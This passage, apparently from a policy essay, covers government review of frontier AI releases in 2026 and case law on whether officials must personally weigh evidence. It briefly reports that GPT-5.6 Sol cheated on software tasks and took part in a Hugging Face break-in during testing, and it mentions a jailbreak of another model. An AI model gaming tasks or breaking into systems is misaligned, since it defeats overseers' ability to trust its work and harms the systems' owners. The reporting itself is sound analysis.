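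Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the jailbreak was real but gave an attacker almost no new capability.

The summary in the Heron example made a model look safer than it was, but the Fable case suggests that a summary can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The statement "Researchers have bypassed the safeguards on the most capable hacking model" is true and alarming. To find out how much the bypass mattered, someone would have to read the report and then ask what weaker models could do. The public doesn't know whether the official who approved the directive did either of these things.

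Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The government may have had classified evidence that it couldn't share, and it had reason to act quickly if it thought criminals could use the jailbreak over the weekend. Still, according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

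Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The executive order had been carefully written to avoid anything like an approval. Lutnick also reportedly wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases, look for security risks and report malicious activity.

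Lutnick's reported statement didn't explain what standard Fable had met. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would also be useful to officials, because they would need to know the details of a jailbreak to score it.

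Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. About 20 companies got access at first.

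The accounts differ slightly on the government's part in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Axios reported that the government had approved their participation, and Sam Altman told staff in an internal memo obtained by The Information that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

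The idea of a phased release came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had evidently thought it was talking to the right people. A company that doesn't know which agencies have to agree can't tell whether the officials whose approval it needs have seen its evidence.

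The government doesn't appear to have cited any legal power when it made the request. OpenAI agreed, but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The request came two weeks after the Fable directive. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the directive was an implicit threat to every other developer, so the process was voluntary in name only. The Center is an advocacy group and highly critical of Trump, but its point doesn't depend on his motives. Any company that had just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight would probably agree to a request.

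On 8 July the government gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. OpenAI had already published some of its own evidence, including tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers in which GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. The government didn't publish what it had found, or what had changed since June.

The review also seems to have focused on hacking. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. An official considering only whether criminals could misuse the model might have had no reason to ask about this. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in happened during a test without the usual guardrails, so it doesn't make the approval wrong, but a review of the safeguards for customers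 would not have covered that danger.

### The unpublished framework

A TechCrunch article published on 9 July covered the lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve AI models, including Sol and Fable, according to a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose analyst contributed to the article (*How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?*, 2026). A day earlier, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that even the administration didn't know what a company would have to do to get approval.

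The framework that the executive order called for was supposed to settle this. Several technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft, but Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

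People who had heard about the framework described parts of it to reporters. Developers can hand over a state-of-the-art model that poses a national security risk for up to 30 days before release, but a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared to be outside the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it explicitly places no restriction on open models once their developers have released them.

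The government also reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more relevant, because an early version may behave quite differently from the one customers get. But it also means officials get the evidence when the company has a launch date and strong reason to press for a quick answer. OpenAI's own testers were in a similar position before the GPT-4o launch.

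Some of the secrecy may be justified, because publishing details of the hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them or show attackers what officials worry about most. But that wouldn't justify hiding which agency decides or what kinds of evidence it considers. The reviewers may well examine models closely. Anthropic has promised them early access to its models and safeguards, with its own staff working beside them, so a government tester could know more about a model than the executive who approved it. But the final decision may be made by another official who has only the tester's summary. Outsiders can't check, because the public doesn't know who that official is.

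OpenAI put its next major model, Astra, through a voluntary review before releasing it in September. Altman called the review a "productive process" in an on-stage interview with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither said what the reviewers had examined or what would have made them say no.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided it discloses the restriction and is accountable to the courts. That would at least require officials to give reasons. It would also give the government a clear power to restrict models, which the executive order doesn't create.

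### Testing in Britain and registration in China

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. It also studies whether models could escape human control, and tries to break their safeguards. It often tests models before release, as it did with Fable 5, but it depends on developers for access.

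The institute doesn't approve releases. When the British government set it up in 2023, ministers said that it would not be a regulator and that its tests were not meant to certify systems as safe. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, who decides what to do. Its findings are therefore most valuable as evidence from outside the company, and they help only if they reach the person who signs off. A developer's announcement that the institute has tested its model doesn't mean that the institute was satisfied with the results.

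China comes closest to requiring approval by law. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company sends its documents to the regulator's provincial office, which checks them and can test the service before the national office takes over the application. The regulator publishes lists of registered services. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework in late 2025, but they still have to register their public chatbots.

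Chinese developers also know the pass marks. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company asks its model at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

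Most of these tests concern what a chatbot says, including whether it undermines "core socialist values", discriminates against people or infringes their rights. They don't measure whether the model can break into a computer, so Heron could score well on all the questions and still find the gap in the network settings. The Measures also would not cover a dangerous model that only staff can use, because they don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

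## Must the person who decides have considered the evidence? The American cases

When an American statute requires an official to hold a full hearing before deciding, that official must personally consider the evidence. The Supreme Court established this duty in 1936, in a dispute over the fees for selling cattle, though it let officials rely heavily on their staff. Five years later it held that lawyers should not question officials about how they reached their decisions, which makes the duty very hard to enforce. These cases concern government officials, and whether any such duty applies to the people who approve AI releases is a separate question.

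### The Kansas City stockyards

In April 1930 the Secretary of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the rates charged at the Kansas City Stock Yards by market agencies, which bought and sold livestock on commission. A 1921 statute let the Secretary set their maximum rates, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary heard the lawyers' arguments. In June 1933 the Secretary signed an order cutting the rates. In it, he stated that he had carefully considered the entire record.

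The agencies brought fifty suits. They alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence, or considered their arguments, and that everything he knew about the case came from talking to his department's employees. The trial court struck out these allegations without finding out whether they were true. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether the allegations would matter if true.

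The government warned that its agencies might stop functioning if losing parties could make officials testify about how carefully they had considered a case. It thought the public already had enough protection, because officials take legal responsibility for what they sign and the law presumes that they are conscientious.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote, in a sentence that lawyers still quote. When an official acts within his powers under this statute, courts treat his findings of fact as conclusive. Hughes explained that they do so because they assume the official has considered the evidence and conscientiously drawn his conclusions from it. An official who hasn't considered the evidence hasn't earned that deference.

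Hughes did not think it was enough that a court could check whether the evidence supported the findings. If the authority belonged to the department as a whole, he pointed out, one official could hear the evidence and reach a conclusion, and another who had heard nothing could replace it with a different one for reasons of policy. He also did not accept the order's description of the Secretary's careful consideration as conclusive, because any official could then satisfy the statute by saying that he had considered the evidence.

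Hughes immediately limited the rule. "Hear" includes reading, since the parties can argue in writing. An examiner can take the evidence, and competent subordinates can sift and analyse it. But the officer who decides must "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies the decision. Hughes acknowledged that this duty might be onerous.

Receiving the papers, one of the four levels of review, clearly isn't enough. A good summary could be enough if it gives the official sufficient evidence to weigh. A bare recommendation presumably isn't enough, because the official can appraise only the adviser's reputation. The Court didn't specify how detailed a summary had to be. It set aside *Local Government Board v Arlidge*, a British case the government had cited, because it concerned a different sort of administrative action.

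### Why delegation was a separate question

The government also argued that the Acting Secretary who heard the arguments was really the Assistant Secretary, and that a statute allowed the Secretary to assign him duties. Hughes replied that this would have mattered if the Assistant Secretary had also made the findings and signed the order. The only question then would have been whether the Secretary could lawfully give him that power, which the Court did not decide.

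The agencies alleged something different, that one man had heard the arguments and another, who had heard nothing, took responsibility for the order. An official who delegates a decision also passes on the duty to consider the evidence, but one who only gets help with it keeps both the decision and the duty. If he signs whatever an assistant puts in front of him, he gets the convenience of delegation while appearing to decide for himself.

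### What the Secretary had read

The case went back to the trial court, and the Secretary testified. The transcript of the evidence was about 10,000 pages long, with more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and the department had collected all of it before he took office. He kept the record on his desk and dipped into it from time to time to get a general idea of it. He thought the agencies' briefs probably contained the essence of the evidence, so he took them home and read them, along with a transcript of the oral argument. He also had several meetings with the department's chief lawyer and with officials from its Bureau of Animal Industry, who had drafted 180 findings. He changed a few of the rates and signed. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the bureau's men.

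In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Secretary of Agriculture's order setting maximum rates for market agencies at a stockyard, because of how the findings had been prepared. The Bureau of Animal Industry, which had in effect prosecuted the agencies, wrote the findings and discussed them privately with the Secretary. The agencies didn't see them until they received the final order. Chief Justice Hughes compared this to a judge who lets the plaintiff's lawyer draft the findings, discusses them with him in private, and adopts them without showing the other side. The Court did not rule that the Secretary had read too little of the evidence, and Hughes assumed he had understood it well enough.

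When the Court refused the government's request for a rehearing, it said that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence", as the 1936 decision required. The opinion it had been asked to reconsider, however, suggests that he may have considered the evidence enough. The two are easier to reconcile if the Court's real objection was that he took ready-made findings from one side of a dispute, because an official who does that lets a party to the case weigh the evidence for him, however many briefs he has read.

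The agencies' lawyers had conceded that the Secretary didn't need to read everything, but argued that where the evidence could support more than one conclusion, his staff had to present both sides fairly and leave the choice to him. The Court didn't adopt this as a test, but it sensibly describes what a summary would need if the person reading it is really going to decide.

### The end of the questioning

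By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, it was over more than half a million dollars that the agencies had charged above the disputed rates. The trial court had held the money while the suits were going on. To settle who should get it, the Secretary reopened the case and in 1939 set rates for those years at the same level as before. The agencies challenged this order too. Over the government's objection, the trial court let their lawyers question the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates.

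In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the trial court should never have allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to be questioned about how he reached his decision. The Secretary had handled an enormous record much as judges do, and questioning a judge this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". Frankfurter concluded that officials who do similar work deserved the same respect.

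Hughes had compared the Secretary to a judge to explain why he had to consider the evidence. Frankfurter used the same comparison to stop people asking the Secretary whether he had done so. Hughes joined Frankfurter's opinion, so he evidently didn't think that barring the question removed the duty.

Frankfurter also relied on a remark from the 1938 opinion, that it was not the courts' function to probe the Secretary's mental processes. He quoted it without its final condition, "if he gave the hearing which the law required". The omission matters because a court could ask which documents the Secretary had read, and when, without probing his mental processes by asking what he thought of them. The 1941 decision ruled out both kinds of question.

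The decision has a strong practical justification. Nearly every important government order disappoints someone who could challenge it in court, and a cabinet secretary who had to defend how he reviewed the evidence each time would have little time left to review it. But after 1941, the decision also protected officials who had ignored the evidence.

### The file in Overton Park

Challengers who can't question the official can still examine the papers. The leading case concerned a plan to build a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The highway would have destroyed 26 of the park's 342 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Federal law prohibited the Secretary of Transportation from funding a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved the road without explaining why there was no such alternative. Residents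 and conservation groups sued, arguing among other things that he had simply gone along with the Memphis City Council.

In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the government defended the Secretary of Transportation's decision with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit, and the lower courts accepted them. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the statements as after-the-fact explanations. The trial court had to review the decision on the full record that was before the Secretary when he made it.

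Courts assume that officials did their duty properly unless there is strong proof otherwise, and the Secretary benefited from this presumption of regularity. But Marshall held that the presumption did not protect the decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". The trial court had to check whether the Secretary had considered the relevant factors and whether he had made a clear error of judgement.

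Marshall also explained when a court could make officials testify:

- If the official made findings at the time of the decision, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" first.
- If there are no such findings, the court may require testimony, because there may be no other way to review the decision. It can also accept findings written afterwards, but it must view them critically.

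This gives officials a good reason to explain their decisions in writing before anyone sues. It gives them little reason to read the evidence, because a subordinate can draft the findings, and once those are in the file they protect whoever signed them from questions. The record "before the Secretary" can also include documents he never opened, so the phrase describes only level one, receiving the papers.

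A challenger can still use the file. If it contains a serious warning that the official's reasons don't address, a court may find that he failed to consider a relevant factor. It then matters little whether he never saw the warning or saw it and ignored it. Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice William Brennan, would have gone further. He found nothing in the record to show that the Secretary had even tried to follow the statute, and wanted to send the matter back to the Secretary to start again.

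### Thirteen days at the FDA

Alexander Schmidt became head of the Food and Drug Administration on 12 July 1973. On 25 July he signed two long sets of rules on foods for special diets. The agency had proposed revising its rules on these foods in 1962, and later held hearings that lasted almost two years and produced more than 32,000 pages of testimony. After it published tentative versions in January 1973, it received 1,000 pages of formal objections and 20,000 letters. In those 13 days Schmidt also signed other regulations, proposals and notices. According to the rules, he had considered the evidence, the examiner's report and all the objections.

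He would have had to read about 2,500 pages a day to finish the testimony alone. A trade association and a vitamin company asked to question him under oath. They accepted that they couldn't probe his mental processes, but said they were entitled to find out whether he had considered the matter at all.

In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Henry Friendly (1974) refused to order the testimony, though he had no doubt that his court could. Schmidt only had to have considered the summaries of the objections and the agency's answers in the published rules, and to have discussed them with his staff. Friendly thought this was possible in 13 days, though unenviable. The court would presume that Schmidt had done it unless there was very powerful evidence to the contrary.

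Friendly's reasons were mostly practical. Schmidt's predecessor had actively helped develop the rules, and nobody would have complained about the timing if he had stayed to sign them. Friendly thought government would become impossible if each new commissioner had to master every pending file personally. He also thought that the 1941 decision had taken back "most or all" of what the Court had given in 1936. He agreed with the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis that the decision had returned the law to a 1903 ruling, under which courts would not ask how much an official had investigated or known before deciding.

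This decision makes the presumption of regularity very hard to overcome. The challengers had about as good a case as outsiders can usually build from public facts, and it fell far short. Challengers need strong evidence of misconduct before they can question an official, but usually only the official and his staff have that evidence.

Other courts have been equally willing to let officials rely on summaries. In *Normile v. McFague* (1982), the First Circuit quoted a 1967 decision under which an official may rely on subordinates' reports "without reading the full transcript", and described the point as well settled.

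### Votes cast by assistants

But later in 1974, the same appeals court found that members of the National Labor Relations Board had broken this duty. The restaurant company KFC had asked the board to review a union election, and the board refused in a telegram signed "By direction of the Board". Only one of the three members responsible had attended the meeting, and staff assistants had voted for the other two.

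The court refused KFC's request for the board's internal papers but ordered the board to state when, and to what extent, each member had taken part. The board then disclosed the proxy votes, and its lawyer conceded that he had no proof that either absent member had ever considered the case. Voting this way was apparently normal for routine requests.

In *KFC National Management Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board*, Judge J. Joseph Smith (1974) held invalid the votes that assistants had cast for board members. Assistants could summarise cases, write legal memos and draft opinions, but they could not decide cases. He distinguished an earlier case in which assistants had lawfully cast votes, because there the members had first considered the matter and told them how to vote. Congress had let the board delegate election disputes to its regional directors, but it had not let members delegate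 the review of the directors' decisions to their own staff.

Smith read the stockyard cases more generously than Friendly had. He took them to mean that the people legally responsible for a decision must actually make it, but that courts mostly cannot examine how they do so. Both 1974 results fit this reading. The labour board lost because it admitted that two members had taken no part, whereas nobody at the FDA made a similar admission about Schmidt. The court's order also shows that asking only who took part, and when, can expose a breach without anyone having to explain their thinking.

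### Judging witnesses from a transcript

Sometimes even reading the whole record isn't enough. The pharmacy board in Washington, D.C. accused a pharmacist named Albert Feldman of filling five prescriptions for cortisone, which was scarce and expensive, with cheap vitamin C pills. In June 1955 it held a six-day hearing on whether to renew his licence. It didn't announce its refusal until April 1959, and by then four of its five members were new.

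In *Feldman v. Board of Pharmacy of Dist. of Columbia*, Judge Cayton (1960) reversed the board's decision even though its lawyer said that the new members had reviewed the transcript and exhibits. Such a review would be at least level three, and far more than Friendly later expected of Schmidt. But Feldman firmly denied the charge, and the outcome depended partly on which witnesses the board believed. The new members had never seen any of them testify, so they couldn't fairly judge him from "a cold record" four years later.

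Cayton recognised two main exceptions. Officials who weren't at a hearing can decide a case if the person who conducted the hearing gives them a report, or if the parties agree on the facts and dispute only the law. Under the first exception, a board can rule on testimony from witnesses it has never seen, provided the report covers what they said.

Unlike the food companies, Feldman could prove his case from the dates the members joined the board, without asking anyone what they had read.

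### Which decisions carry the duty

Feldman's case was an adjudication, in which officials apply the law to a particular person or company. In rulemaking, they set general rules for the future. A legal glossary, LSU Law's *Agency Head*, describes the duty to consider the evidence as strictest in adversarial adjudication and loosest in rulemaking where an agency invites public comments on a draft. The head of an agency should usually know the major issues and do some thinking of their own, but doesn't have to read the whole record.

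The difference makes sense. An official deciding whether to end someone's career over disputed facts should weigh those facts personally. A general rule affects many people and depends more on policy and technical advice, so it matters less that one person has absorbed all the evidence.

Setting stockyard rates was legislative in nature, much like making a rule, but Congress had required a full hearing, so in 1936 the Supreme Court treated the Secretary's duty as similar to a judge's. Hughes contrasted this duty with "ordinary executive action", in which an official can properly consider things outside the evidence. Much of what government departments do is ordinary executive action, which the 1936 rule wasn't written for.

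The only hearing the law required for the Memphis highway approval was one that local officials held to inform residents and get their views. The approval was neither rulemaking nor an adjudication after a formal hearing, and Marshall didn't hold that the Secretary had to hear the evidence in the 1936 sense. But the statute limited what the Secretary could approve, so the trial court could test his decision against the record even without a "full hearing" requirement to enforce.

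Schwartz (1996), in *Adjudication and the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that no agency of any size could follow Hughes's rule literally. Before 1946, cases passed through so many specialists that nobody outside could tell who had really decided them. For formal adjudications, Congress addressed this problem in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which generally gives the first decision to the official who conducts the hearing. That official, now called an administrative law judge, has some independence from the agency. If nobody appeals, the decision stands.

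On appeal, the heads of the agency can decide the case afresh, although they never saw the witnesses. In 1955 the Supreme Court confirmed that they don't have to defer to the official who saw them. Later courts have increasingly expected agency heads to explain why they disagree with that official, and Schwartz wanted Congress to limit their power to overrule that official.

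## When may a decision-maker rely on a summary? Cases from Britain, Australia and Europe

British and Australian courts usually let ministers decide from a summary, as long as it is accurate and covers everything the law requires them to consider. If it omits a fact the minister must consider, the decision can be unlawful even if the minister did not know about that fact. Australian courts have also used emails and time stamps to work out whether a minister could have considered the papers. American courts have been reluctant to make this kind of inquiry since the Morgan cases. European Union law also requires the experts whose advice a decision-maker follows to understand the subject.

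### Departments that decide as institutions

Before the First World War, a London borough council declared a house unfit to live in. The landlord, William Arlidge, appealed to the Local Government Board, a government department. An inspector held a public inquiry and reported to the Board, which rejected the appeal. Arlidge never found out which official had decided his case, and he wasn't allowed to address that official or see the inspector's report.

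In *Local Government Board v Arlidge*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found nothing unlawful in this. Lord Shaw called "wholly unfounded" the assumption that natural justice, the basic legal standard of fair procedure, required a department to follow a court's methods. The department had to be fair, but it could have one person collect the evidence and another weigh it, as departments normally do.

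The Court of Appeal went further in the *Carltona* case of 1943. During the war, an assistant secretary had signed the letter by which the government took over a food factory. The company objected that the minister responsible had never considered the matter. The court replied that ministers have too many duties to perform them all in person, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* also quotes Lord Greene's statement that "no court can interfere" if the executive uses such a power in good faith.

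*Carltona* allows an official to make a decision on a minister's behalf. It is often taken as permission for ministers not to read the papers, but it doesn't settle how much they must know when they make a decision themselves. The assistant secretary in the case could have read every page on the factory before signing.

### Recommendations without the evidence

New Zealand's Dairy Production and Marketing Board decided which factories the farmers in each area could supply. To settle one dispute, it had a committee of its members hold a hearing. The committee's report made recommendations but didn't set out the evidence, and the full board adopted the recommendations.

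The farmers who objected lost in the New Zealand courts and appealed to the Privy Council in London. The outcome of the case, *Jeffs and Others v New Zealand Dairy Production Marketing Board and Others* (reported at lawreports.nz), depended partly on whether the board had to consider all the evidence. In October 1966 the Privy Council ruled for the farmers because the board was required to hear the people affected before it decided, but had decided without knowing what they had said.

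The Privy Council accepted that the board could have appointed someone to take the evidence, without every member attending the hearing. An accurate summary might have been enough if it had adequately disclosed the evidence and the arguments. The committee's report failed because it gave the board a conclusion without anything to check it against. OpenAI's Appendix B would allow a report like that, since it requires only that the advisory group's recommendations inform the chief executive's decision.

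English judges were less strict with Britain's Race Relations Board, which investigated complaints of discrimination. A college lecturer, Selvarajan, had complained to the board, and in January 1973 one of its committees confirmed an officer's recommendation against him. His MP later said in a parliamentary debate that four of the six committee members present had not received the papers. The MP was relying on the legal scholar J. A. G. Griffith, who considered the case one of the most remarkable Court of Appeal decisions of its period.

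Selvarajan lost in *Regina v Race Relations Board, Ex parte Selvarajan*. Lord Denning said that an investigating body could employ assistants "to do all the preliminary work and leave much to them", but that "in the end" it must come to its own decision. He treated this as a duty of the body as a whole. That standard is lenient towards a committee in which most members don't have the papers, because those members can do little more than trust the others.

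But the Race Relations Board was an investigator and couldn't itself impose a penalty. The High Court in London was stricter with the Army Board, which had to rule on a soldier's complaint of racial discrimination. The Board's members had each read the papers separately and reached their own conclusions. In 1991 the court held that they had to consider all the relevant evidence and meet to decide. The soldier couldn't take his complaint to an industrial tribunal, so the Army Board's decision mattered more to him.

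### The fact that the briefing left out

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate. Australia's leading case on this, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), concerned a land claim in the Alligator Rivers region of the Northern Territory, where the company Peko hoped to mine uranium. A commissioner recommended granting land to the Aboriginal claimants. His report also had to cover the harm a grant would do to others, but he underestimated the harm to Peko because the company hadn't told him exactly where a valuable deposit lay.

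Peko later wrote to the government with the correct location. By the time the decision was due, a new minister had taken over, and his department's briefing didn't mention the correction. He accepted the commissioner's recommendation. The High Court of Australia held that he had failed to consider something the statute required him to consider, and that his decision was invalid.

The minister had read what his department gave him, and Peko had caused the original mistake. But the statute made him the only person who could weigh the harm to the company against the benefit of the grant, and his department already had the correct information. The judges found that most such statutes imply a duty to decide on the most current material available.

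In *Peko-Wallsend*, Justice Gerard Brennan wrote that a decision-maker needn't bring to mind "all the minutiae", only the "salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". He accepted that ministers would see a case largely as their officials saw it. But if the officials left out a salient fact, he wrote, the minister's "ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision". The High Court of Australia quoted that passage with approval in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024).

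This rule puts the risk of a bad summary on the person who relies on it. A minister who wants the decision to survive a legal challenge has a reason to ask officials what they left out, and officials have a reason to mention awkward facts. But the rule applies only if the challenger shows that the law obliged the minister to consider the omitted fact and that the fact wasn't trivial.

The English Court of Appeal took much the same position in 2005, when the National Association of Health Stores challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. The association complained that officials hadn't told the minister about the views of a leading expert on complementary medicine. The government argued, among other things, that the officials' knowledge was enough because it counted as the minister's.

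Lord Justice Sedley rejected this argument. He thought it would be bad for government if a minister could lawfully decide a matter he knew nothing about because somebody in the department knew all about it. The minister had to know, or be told, enough to take into account everything the law required him to consider. He didn't have to know everything relevant, and the ban survived because the law hadn't required him to consider the missing information.

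The government's argument had some support. In an earlier planning case, Lord Diplock had said that the collective knowledge of a department's civil servants should be treated as the minister's own. The High Court of Australia quoted him in 2024 but drew a conclusion less favourable to ministers, that the department's mistakes should then be treated as the minister's too. Officials can supply expertise that the minister lacks, but under either court's approach the minister can't rely on a crucial fact that only officials had.

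### An adviser's assurance

Some statutes require more of the minister personally. In July 1994 Robert Tickner, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs, imposed a 25-year ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. The law let him do this to protect a significant Aboriginal area, but he first had to consider a report by someone he had nominated and any representations from the public that were attached to it, and he couldn't delegate this task.

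The report, by Professor Cheryl Saunders, came with about 400 representations. They reached his office in Canberra on Friday 8 July, while he was in or near Sydney and very busy, and he signed the prohibition the next day. Staff had faxed him some of the representations. His adviser, Ms Kee, had read them and told him that the report reflected them adequately.

A family developing a marina on the island challenged the decision. Kee testified for about three days, and the trial judge found her account of her discussions with Tickner "vague and nebulous". On appeal, in *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), Chief Justice Michael Black of the Federal Court of Australia saw no reason to disturb that finding, but he thought the process would have been flawed even with better evidence. The statute required the minister to consider the representations, but Tickner had relied on somebody's opinion that another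 document reflected them.

Black defined consideration as "an active intellectual process" directed at the material. He allowed staff to sort the representations, group the identical ones together and summarise technical documents. The meaning of some other representations depended on their photographs or form, and the minister had to see those himself. Although the matter was urgent, Black refused to relax the duty.

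The hardest part of the case concerned two appendices in sealed envelopes, marked as not to be read by men because they described secret traditions of Aboriginal women. Tickner respected this and left them to Kee, who assured him that everything in them supported the report. Black held that this wasn't enough either, since the statute made no exception for secret material. Tickner lost even though he had a much better reason for not reading than most busy officials do. Black answered the obvious unfairness by saying that people should know the rule in advance, so that they can decide what to submit.

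The court also found that the public notice had been too vague, so reading all 400 representations wouldn't have saved the decision.

### Seven hundred pages in 48 minutes

At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, an Australian court set aside the cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. The immigration minister wanted to cancel the visas again before the men were released. He had to make the decision personally, and the men had no right to a hearing first.

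Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) sets out what happened that evening almost minute by minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:37 pm | An official emails the minister's office about 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao |
| 7:43 pm | The official emails about 330 pages on Mr Taulahi |
| 7:49 pm | A member of the minister's staff texts that he should have it sorted "in 40 min" |
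| 8:08 pm | The department sends corrected documents on Mr Carrascalao |
| 8:18 pm | The minister cancels Mr Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | The minister cancels Mr Carrascalao's visa |

So the minister had at most 48 minutes for both cases, minus the time his staff needed to print the papers. To finish all 700 pages, he would have had to read one about every four seconds.

The minister could have argued that he didn't need to. The department's submissions and draft reasons came to only about 40 pages, which a fast reader might finish in that time. He had also cancelled both visas earlier in the year, so he already knew something about the men. The judges accepted that he could use summaries and that his earlier knowledge counted. They also said that they would not lightly find that a minister had failed to consider a case, and that the men had to prove such a failure with clear evidence.

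They still ruled against him. He had been under pressure to decide before the men were released, but he had created that pressure himself, since his office wanted to prevent their release. The department had told him to record his decision "after considering all of the material", and he had signed a page stating that he had considered all the information before him. The material was long, and he gave no evidence about what he had read or how much he remembered from before. The court set aside both decisions and ordered the men's release.

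The judges listed three limits on relying on a summary. A materially deficient summary may suggest that the minister didn't go about the decision properly. A summary may also be unsuitable for a substantive argument, which can lose its force when someone else condenses it. And if the summary includes advice to look at a particular document, the minister has to take that advice into account.

Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, criticised the judgment in two respects but agreed that the court had established a lack of active engagement overall.

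Other Australian cases had already treated the time available to decision-makers as evidence of whether they had considered the material. In one from 1996, also about Aboriginal heritage, the representations would have taken some days to read and the minister had only a few days at most. His adviser testified that the minister normally read everything. The trial judge paused the case to let the minister give evidence himself, and when he gave none, the court concluded that he hadn't considered the representations. In a 1982 planning case, a local council lost because some of its members hadn't had a reasonable opportunity to understand late changes before they voted.

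The American challengers who calculated that the head of the FDA would have had to read 2,500 pages a day could not question him. The two men in the Australian case didn't need to question their minister, because they had the department's emails and text messages and sworn statements from its officials. Some of this evidence existed only because a judge had demanded to know why the men were still in detention. Without such evidence, they would have had little more than the minister's signed statement that he had given "full consideration" to everything.

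Deciding quickly or adopting a draft unchanged does not always invalidate a decision either. In a later case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal by a man who complained that the minister had adopted the department's draft reasons without changing a word.

### How much engagement is enough?

The phrase "active intellectual process" worried some judges, because a court that disliked a decision could always find that the official hadn't thought hard enough. In *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the High Court of Australia tried to give the duty clearer limits. The plaintiff was a South Sudanese man who had lived in Australia since he was 19. The government cancelled his visa after he received a 12-month sentence for assault, and he argued that he would face persecution, torture and death if he had to go back.

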